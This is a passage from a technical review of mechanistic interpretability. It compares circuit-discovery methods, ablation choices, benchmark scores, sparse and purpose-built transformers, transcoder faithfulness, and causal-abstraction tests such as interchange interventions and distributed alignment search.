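3. Divide the possible totals into cells of width δ. If no edge changes a logit by more than B, there are at most about (2sB/δ + 1)^D cells.
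4. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall into the same cell, so their logits nearly match. If a cell contains enough circuits, some pair in it must also have a low IoU.
5. If a circuit's logits are all within γ/2 of the full model's, its top answer is the same.

The counting shows only that two circuits match each other. Both could be wrong in the same way, so the proof needs a separate assumption that they are close to the full model.

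The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts one removable term for each head and MLP layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which gives about 10⁴⁶ circuits of 78 terms. Even if no term changes a logit by more than δ and only the two names' logits matter, that many circuits guarantee a match on only ten prompts. Choosing 1,000 of the model's 32,500 edges would extend the guarantee to about 290 prompts. The theorem doesn't prove that matches are common on larger sets, though they could be, because IOI prompts are so similar that many of the cells may never occur.

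The paper also depends on the linear approximation where it is least reliable. The approximation describes small changes to the model, but a sheaf sets about 97% of the edges to zero. The theorem also omits normalisation, so it does not account for the rescaling that such large removals cause.

### Working subnetworks in random networks

A search can find a subgraph that performs a task even among untrained weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues trained a mask on an image classifier with random weights in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020). The resulting subnetwork performed as well as a somewhat smaller network trained in the usual way. Pensia and colleagues proved in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via Subset Sum* (2020) that pruning a moderately larger random network is enough to approximate any given network. Chang and Bergen later found a subnetwork for one-token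 predictions in a language model that had random weights everywhere except the embeddings.

These searches could remove individual weights, so they had far more choices than a search over edges. An edge search may therefore find less in a random network, but researchers need to test this before they treat each new sheaf as a mechanism the model learned. They could scramble GPT-2 small's weights and run the same search, with the same overlap penalty and limited to the same number of edges. If it still found many accurate sheaves, the number of sheaves in the trained model would mainly reflect how flexible the search is. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports no such control.

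### Different circuits for the same computation

Low overlap doesn't show that two circuits compute the answer differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* investigated this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word.

The researchers took the words for each condition from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a control mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands had different edges, and rarer words gave larger circuits. From these differences alone, the researchers might have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

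But the edges found only for one band also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal values from prompts in different bands were also interchangeable. Repeated runs within a single band produced different circuits too, so circuits can differ in structure even when the kind of word stays the same.

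This could have happened because the tests couldn't detect real differences. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the tests detected the difference. But in the main experiment, the tests could reliably detect only accuracy advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also didn't look for differences between token positions or inside components.

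*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* report similar findings, but the first takes a shared core and successful transfer as evidence of a single computation, while the second takes low overlap as evidence of many mechanisms. The 11-edge IOI core fits the single-computation interpretation better, although nobody has yet swapped internal values between the IOI sheaves.

A common shortcut in testing can hide these differences. When ACDC selects only one edge leaving a head, some researchers test the circuit with every edge leaving that head, including those ACDC rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges, so a circuit's high score can come from edges that aren't in it.

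### Results that change from run to run

Some of the variation comes from arbitrary choices in the search. ACDC tests the heads within each layer in numerical order, although their numbering is arbitrary. When *All Circuits Lead to Rome* varied this order on IOI, using interchange values, only 174 of the 608 edges that ACDC selected in at least one run appeared in every circuit. Attribution patching also selected different edges when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts.

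Edge Pruning was much more consistent when its circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. The least similar pair of IOI circuits had an IoU of 34%, compared with 6.4% when the circuits only had to give the right answer. Many of the alternative circuits may therefore exist because the usual test is so easy to pass.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean. A different sample can therefore easily move an edge across the threshold for inclusion in the circuit.

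They then created 100 new datasets by sampling prompts with replacement from the original, and searched for a circuit using each. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits had an average IoU of 56.1%. The average was 79% for newly generated datasets and 79.9% for paraphrased prompts.

Changing the search settings sometimes had a much larger effect. On the greater-than task in a small Llama model, two circuits, one with 10 edges and the other with 28, had an IoU of 8.6%. Because they differed in size, their IoU could not have exceeded 36% even if the larger had contained the smaller. On IOI in the same model, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. These IOI circuits show that the search is unreliable, but they disagree with the model too often to be alternative explanations of the task.

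Méloux and colleagues accept that instability doesn't prove that several valid circuits exist, since small samples or inaccurate estimates may also cause it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average intersection over union (IoU) over at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 80%.

### Datasets that mix mechanisms

Circuits may also differ because the prompts really do require different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset. One was addition, and the other was remembering which object is in which box. They scored the circuits so that 1 means matching the full model's logit difference, and 0 means doing no better than with every component replaced. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

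| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits didn't work on each other's prompts, but the mixed dataset produced one circuit that worked on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit. Someone who saw only its high scores might have looked for a single algorithm to explain the whole circuit.

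Circuits can also differ between variants of one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing features such as the number of people in an IOI sentence or the position of the object in a list. They found a separate circuit for each variant and compared 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth.

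A one-way result is hard to interpret because one circuit may contain the other's mechanism and something more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms. Circuits in these pairs also had the least overlap, with a median IoU of 45%, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions. The difference is small, so overlap alone would be a poor way to identify these pairs.

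Rai and colleagues suggest estimating every edge's effect on each prompt, grouping prompts with similar patterns of effects, and then finding a circuit for each group. When prompts from different tasks were mixed together, this method separated them perfectly. For four of the seven pairs that didn't transfer, it also produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants, while random grouping did so for only two. For the other 129 pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping, so researchers still have to test whether each group reflects a real difference in the model.

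### Finding the whole family

If several circuits are valid, researchers could report all of them, but finding them all is difficult. A search that rewards working circuits tends to return large ones with unnecessary parts, while a search that rewards small circuits keeps returning the smallest one.

Tsui and colleagues instead reward each circuit for what it adds to the others in its batch. Their method assumes that any group containing a working circuit also works. Suppose {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {c, d} all work. Once {a, b} is known, {a, b, c} gets no reward because it contains {a, b}, but {c, d} still gets one because it contains neither of the others. The method found 67% of the minimal solutions to logic formulas that had about 18 each, while the best alternatives found 24%.

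They also applied it to exam questions in ten subjects, treating the 476 attention heads and MLP layers of Qwen3-1.7B as components. The method found an average of 8.9 circuits per subject that passed the test but failed it without any one of their components. In one subject, it found 14 circuits with a median of 55 components. Together these circuits used 189 components, only seven of which were in all 14.

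The paper's own experiment with enlarged circuits showed that the assumption behind the reward often fails in language models, so the list may be incomplete. The circuits also depend heavily on the questions used to find them. To pass the test, a circuit had to remove at least 80% of the KL divergence caused by replacing every component, but on new questions the circuits removed an average of only 38%.

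Even so, a family of circuits suggests useful experiments that a single circuit doesn't. All 14 circuits share seven components, and each circuit fails if any one of the seven is removed. Researchers could remove these components from the intact model, one at a time, to test whether it needs them too. If the model still answers correctly without one of them, it must have another way to do the task that the search missed.

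## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known or made simple

When two subgraphs of GPT-2 small can both do a task, researchers have no ground truth for which one the model uses. They can create that ground truth by building a network around a chosen mechanism. They can also train networks with few connections or active neurons, which leaves less room for redundancy. If the circuit and sheaf criteria disagree only because ordinary networks are messy, they should select the same parts in these simpler ones.

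### Networks built around a chosen circuit

Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers, produced the two networks whose circuits Conmy and colleagues recovered exactly with zero ablation. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that such networks are unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. They instead trained 85 transformers to follow compiled programs, and one to follow a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a component, and training then made three demands:

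- The network gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- When a component in the circuit takes its value from another input, the output changes as the program's output would.
- When a component outside the circuit takes its value from another input, the output stays the same.

An earlier method made only the first two demands, and components outside the intended circuit often ended up affecting the output.

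The 16 main models met all three demands on every validation example. Gupta and colleagues then ablated everything outside the circuit at once. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Program | Rest at its mean | Rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Classify words by their emojis | 100% | 100% |
| Alternate capital letters | 91.5% | 98.9% |
| Extract the unique tokens | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 82.9% | 52.7% |
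| Copy the input | 63.2% | 63.4% |

Across the 14 models that choose between labels, accuracy averaged 86% with means and 80% with zeros. Two models that output numbers did much worse, partly because an error of 0.05 counted as a wrong answer.

Several of the chosen circuits are therefore not sufficient on their own, partly because components outside the circuit can still supply constants. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical outside component changed 75% of the outputs, but setting it to its mean changed none. Such a component resembles B in the earlier example.

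The copying model does equally badly under mean ablation, so constants can't explain its failure. But training had disturbed only one component outside the circuit at a time, so those components could still affect the answer together. For later models, Gupta and colleagues disturbed about half of them at once to discourage backups. They accept that the circuits they built in may not be entirely correct, though they also consider zero ablation unreliable. Even in these models, the researchers know the circuit only through the test they used in training.

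### What the benchmarks reward

Gupta and colleagues score a search method by the chance that it ranks a random edge from the built-in circuit above a random edge from outside it. ACDC beat attribution patching and a method that learns a mask over nodes. Interchange interventions define the built-in circuit, so a method scores well by finding edges that are causally relevant in context. A search for sheaves could lose points for selecting a component that supplies a necessary constant.

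Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that mostly uses ordinary language models, for which there is no answer key. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. Everything outside the circuit takes interchange values. They measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and draw a curve through the results. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

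A circuit with f = 1.3 does better than the full model, which raises CPR but worsens CMD as much as f = 0.7 would. CPR therefore measures how well a method finds parts that help with the task, while CMD measures how closely its circuits match the model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for correctly ranking a strongly harmful component near the top, because even the method's small circuits then include that component, which lowers f.

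Both scores reward sufficiency in context, and neither tests the complement. Including just one input to an OR gate gives a perfect f, so a method is not penalized for missing the other input.

The benchmark also includes a model with a built-in IOI circuit. Measuring every edge's effect exactly gave the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but in the built model the same method ranked the edges worse than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where higher is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

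Scoring against an answer key also assumes that there is one right answer. A method that found a different but equally good circuit would score badly, and ordinary models often seem to have several such circuits. The assumption is more reasonable for a network whose training penalised other routes. Even so, Gupta and colleagues had to relax it inside attention heads, because the training doesn't determine whether a head works through its query, key or value. They count the whole head as correct if a method selects any of the three. CPR and CMD don't assume a unique answer, but they also can't show which of two equally good circuits the model uses.

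### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron in such a model connects to only a few others.

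They then chose 20 tasks with two possible next tokens and trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that did each task well. The circuits were made of single neurons and single numbers that a component reads or writes, which are much finer units than attention heads. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its mean over the training text, which avoids making a task easier in the way that averaging over the task's own prompts can.

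The circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits that did equally well in an ordinary, dense model of similar overall quality. When the researchers ablated only the circuit's nodes, performance collapsed, so the same small set of nodes was both sufficient in context and necessary. In the dense models that Punzo and colleagues studied, by contrast, 20 edges were necessary, but a sufficient set required thousands.

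One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works as follows:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer produces two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number from it.
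3. The copied number raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The head's query is nearly the same at every token. Fixing it at a constant throughout the training text raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero. The query is thus another component like B, and setting it to zero would make the head attend equally to every token.

Gao and colleagues also explain why they didn't use interchange values. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching values between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Patching made good scores easier to get but produced less satisfying circuits.

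Sparse weights didn't remove all the redundancy. A circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested computes the depth in one attention layer, and the next layer mostly repeats and amplifies the result. The researchers deleted the repetition by hand and scaled up the original signal to compensate. The simplified circuit could still be used to predict a failure in the intact model. It averages over all the earlier tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The intact model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

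### A circuit for a task the model doesn't do

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 post, repeated this work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. The author then set everything outside the circuit to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than replacing values with their means.

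One task was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" if the name was a man's. A circuit of about ten nodes was enough. The right answers were then changed to the nonsensical "when" for women and "is" for men, and the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. This circuit can't explain how the intact model does the task, because the intact model doesn't do it. As with Chang and Bergen's random weights, the fact that a circuit works in isolation doesn't show that training produced a mechanism. A test for causal relevance would reject the circuit, because the intact model has no such behaviour to disrupt.

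Circuits for sensible tasks could also work differently from the full model. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended evenly to every token and succeeded because the values it copied were close to zero everywhere except at the name. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit.

Another task used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". The two people always had different genders during the search, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The author ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well. When both people had the same gender, many of these circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun, although the full model was right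 81% of the time.

These results count against learned masks with zero ablation more than against sparse training. The author thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the "he" or "she" task would then have needed about 100 nodes. A reader suggested letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate. The circuit would then have to work whether the rest of the model was on, off or partly on, which is harder to achieve by removing a convenient combination of parts.

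### Circuits of twenty neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their model, which generates children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each. For each token, only the eight most active neurons in each layer pass on a value, so almost every neuron is at zero almost all the time. This weakens the usual objection that zero is an unnatural value.

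For each of 16 prompts, they looked for a circuit of neurons behind the model's next word. Faithfulness is the word's probability with all neurons outside the circuit set to zero, divided by its probability in the full model. They also calculated this ratio for the complement, with only the circuit's neurons set to zero. For circuits of 20 neurons, mean faithfulness was 1.01, and removing the circuit left a median of 0.12 of the word's original probability. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect on the one prompt where they tried it.

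Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the neurons outside the circuit lower the word's probability on balance, perhaps by raising the probability of other words. After "The cat saw a mouse and started to", the full model gives "chase" a probability of 81.5%. The 20-neuron circuit has a faithfulness of 1.112, so it gives "chase" about 91%. The average faithfulness of 1.01 combines circuits that give the word a higher probability than the full model does with circuits that give it a lower one, the lowest at 0.906.

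The averages also hide prompts on which the two tests disagree:

| Next word | Neurons needed to keep 95% of the probability | Neurons whose removal leaves 20% or less |
|---|---|---|
| "cry" | 15 | 3 |
| "table" | 19 | 4 |
| "eat" | 11 | 11 |
| "treasure" | 12 | 37 |
| "mirror" | 3 | more than 50 |

Causal relevance and sufficiency in isolation can disagree even when a network's neurons have been made sparse. Three neurons are enough to produce "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them leaves the word with 90.5% of its original probability, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to redundant pathways. For "cry", three neurons are necessary but far from sufficient.

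These are also easy tests of sufficiency. All the attention heads keep running, and a circuit tested on only one prompt could pass by promoting the same word for every prompt. The "eat" circuit seems to do more than that. When the researchers reversed and amplified a neuron that responds to hunger, "eat" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

### The same outputs by a different computation

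Some researchers replace part of a model with a component that is easier to interpret. A transcoder, for example, is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input using only a few active features. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, shows how a transcoder can predict the output correctly but compute it differently from the original layer.

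The layer in this example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Most inputs are random, and a transcoder trained on them learns almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises p and outputs p:

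p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

The original layer needs three active features to handle p, but the transcoder needs only this one. Training rewards the transcoder for using few features, so it also rewards memorising p.

For example, suppose λ is 1, b is 2, and no other feature is active near p. When the input is p, p · x is 3 and the feature correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.9, the original layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because each of its outputs depends on all three inputs.

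Olah's remedy is to compare these dependencies during training, by adding a penalty for the squared difference between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's. A Jacobian is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. Estimating the penalty takes little compute, since it only requires checking how both components respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although some other features were still slightly off. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have steep slopes but are barely active. Olah also doubts that an exact match is desirable in real models, where neurons that each serve several features blur the Jacobian.

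Circuits and sheaves keep the model's own weights, so they can't add a feature like this one. But removing other parts can change what the remaining parts do, as with the head that attends evenly. Olah's remedy suggests testing both whether a subgraph's answers are right and how it responds to small changes.

A later paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found a related problem with transcoders that span several layers. In a toy model with a known circuit, the transcoders represented a computation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations. This sum matched the model's outputs but left out the intermediate steps.

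### From purpose-built networks to ordinary ones

The best evidence that findings carry over from sparse models to dense ones comes from experiments that link the two. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on line endings had a weaker effect. Both experiments show that the dense model uses related information, but not that it has a circuit with the same 12 nodes.

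Small circuits may not always require special training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that circuits built from the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse as those built from specially learned features. But sparse circuits in an ordinary model could still have backups, as they do in the story model.

Model size is a more serious limit. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gupta and colleagues build their circuits into very small models that each do a single task, so no other task uses the same components.

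A method's poor score on a purpose-built network may reflect how the researchers built the network. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in theirs, which may be why attribution patching did badly there, yet the same method came close to the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small. They argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on the largest language models, but this doesn't always follow.

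## Asking what each component computes

Some researchers think an explanation must also say what each part of a network computes, which neither relevance nor sufficiency shows. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller and colleagues describe the main challenge as recovering an algorithm, meaning a complete causal graph that explains how a model will generalise. On this view, a researcher who has a list of heads or edges still has to state what each one does and predict what will happen if it is changed. Hu and colleagues give similar advice for establishing a component's causal role.

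Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of this relation that also covers activation patching and circuit analysis.

### Swapping a sum

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates the method with a small network that adds three numbers, similar to an example used earlier in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The network has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3, and the researcher wants to know how it computes the total.

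1. The researcher proposes an algorithm. It adds the first two numbers to get S, keeps the third number as w, and outputs S + w.
2. The researcher maps the algorithm onto the network. L3 is supposed to carry S, L1 to carry w, and L2 to do nothing.
3. The researcher runs the algorithm on (1, 3, 5), where S is 4 and the output is 9, and on (4, 5, 6), where S is 9.
4. In the first run, the researcher replaces S with the value from the second. The algorithm now outputs 9 + 5 = 14.
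5. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, copying L3's value from the second run into the first. If the network also outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 carries S.

Other hypotheses about L3 mostly predict other outputs:

| What L3 carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |
| The third number | 10 |
| The second number | 11 |
| The first number, or the sum of the second and third | 12 |
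| The sum of the first and third | 13 |
| The sum of the first and second | 14 |
| The total | 15 |

A test of causal relevance shows only whether the output moves away from 9, so L3 would pass it under every hypothesis but the first. The swap is much more informative, but one isn't always enough. Two hypotheses predict 12 here, so the researcher would need a different pair of inputs to separate them.

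Even many swaps can't show that the network has already added the numbers. If L3 were a group of neurons that stored 4 and 5 separately, copying the whole group would still give 14. The researcher would have to check whether some smaller part of the group stores only the first number. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes such comparisons in a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers. It tests each layer against five possible stages: no numbers added, one of the three possible pairs added, or all three numbers added.

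Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the score Méloux and colleagues used for their mappings, is the percentage of swaps on which the network gives the predicted output. The swaps should include some that are predicted to leave the output unchanged. For example, copying L3 from (2, 2, 7) should leave the output at 9, because 2 + 2 is also 4. Stanford AI Lab points out that a model with an imperfect IIA can still do its task perfectly, using a solution that differs from the proposed algorithm.

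Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests only predictions that nothing will change. The researcher replaces every value that, under the hypothesis, can vary without affecting the answer. In the adding network, L3 can take its value from any input whose first two numbers add up to 4, L1 from any input that ends in 5, and L2 from any input at all. The researcher makes all these replacements at once, and in a deeper network also does the same for whatever feeds into each part. If the network performs about as well as before, the hypothesis passes the test.

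Scrubbing can detect when a hypothesis leaves out something important, but not when it includes too much. Suppose the hypothesis is that the exact values of the first two numbers matter to L3, when only their sum does. The replacements for L3 then have to come from inputs that begin with 1 and 3, and the network passes the test easily.

### Subgraphs that share an algorithm

A subgraph can give the right answer when run alone and still not respond to a swap as predicted. In the pronoun task with Leo and Mia, some circuits found the right answer by taking the opposite of the second person's gender. If the proposed algorithm instead looks up the first person's gender, replacing that gender with the other should change "him" to "her", but it would have no effect in these circuits.

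The three-edge IOI sheaf fails differently. It has only one attention head, so it cannot pass information about the repeated name to a name mover, as Wang and colleagues' algorithm requires. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model uses that algorithm.

Two subgraphs with few edges in common can carry out the same algorithm, as the copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* seem to. For identifying the algorithm, whether circuits respond alike to the same swaps matters much more than whether they share many edges.

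Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to detect a shared algorithm without first working out what it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every such network, so they compare samples:

1. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.
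2. They measure how well a linear map can convert the internal activations of one network into those of another.
3. They check whether a variant of the first model is closer to another variant of the same model than to the second model, and then do the same with the models reversed.
4. They repeat this n times, count the number of times s that the variant of the same model was closer, and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

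If the models share an algorithm, a variant of the same model should be closer only about half the time. Each of the n rounds makes two comparisons, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If the algorithms differ, the variant of the same model should be closer nearly every time, so s is about 2n and the score is near 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They built 100 different networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected similarities between different algorithms of the same type.

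On IOI, the average scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier work that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. The test also requires a good circuit for each model beforehand. If the published circuit leaves out a backup component, altering the components outside the circuit might change the algorithm too.

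### When any algorithm fits any network

The addition example assumed that a single neuron carries the sum, but networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) handles this by training a rotation of a layer's activations. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, and the researcher swaps some of these coordinates before reversing the rotation.

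The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that researchers who allow any reversible map can align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that does the task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some setting that produces it. Roughly, a complicated enough map can then use information about where the swapped values came from to set activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

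The proof assumes that the network does the task, but the experiments also found alignments in networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues tested an IOI algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm's IIA was 100% in Pythia models with random weights, at every size they tried. In the model with 410 million parameters, the IIA was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A network with random weights hasn't learned any algorithm for IOI, so the map must have learned to do the task.

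The obvious reply is to restrict the maps. With rotations, the IIA rose during training along with the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end. Another reason to prefer linear maps in a transformer is that, apart from a normalisation step, an attention head computes its query, key and value as linear functions of the residual stream. The head can therefore easily use a variable that lies along a fixed direction.

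This restriction assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, so the search will miss any that it encodes nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly nonlinear representations. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, but Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are encoded this way. They also found that even a linear map's IIA could exceed the model's accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can learn the task too.

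Researchers can also require a map to work on new cases. In another IOI experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, and its IIA was low. This check is useful because a map that captures how the model represents the names' order shouldn't depend on the particular names. But some of their other maps did work on new test data, so passing such a check isn't conclusive. A search for maps therefore needs a control with random weights as much as a search for subgraphs does.

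### Control through a dormant pathway

A single learned direction can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

The third unit alone appears to produce the output. The first contains x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

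Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would produce the same output. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the second unit, which never varies in normal operation.

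Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the names in IOI, so that patching it would make the model choose the repeated name. They searched an MLP layer that contributes little to the task, and also the residual stream just after it. The first column of numbers gives the average fall in the right name's lead, where 100% means that the lead has disappeared:

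| What they patched | Fall in the lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

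The disconnected part of the MLP direction can't affect the output by itself, but removing it eliminates most of the effect. Patching the whole layer doesn't produce the effect either. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They accept that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but consider this unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. By contrast, they conclude that the direction in the residual stream does carry the order of the names, because it keeps most of its effect when they remove the part that the name movers don't read.

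Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the third unit of the copying network also fails when the disconnected part of its direction is removed. Increasing the second unit by 1 and reducing the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction is disconnected. Without that part, patching moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find any structure, since only 4.2% of the answers switched. They see these pathways as facts about how networks represent information, and they think interpretability methods should be able to discover them.

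Wu and colleagues are right that this test can't identify an illusion by itself. Their argument about the 4.2% is less convincing, because several components can contribute to the same task, and a direction that removes nearly half the lead clearly has some effect. This leaves open whether the model does the same thing when nobody intervenes. The experiment with random weights suggests that the direction's effect isn't evidence that training gave this layer a role in the task.

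Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a better comparison with patching the whole state at the same place. They prove that when researchers split a state into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the copying network, patching the third unit changes the output by +4, patching the sum of the first two units changes it by +4, and patching their difference changes it by −4, for a total of +4. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction.

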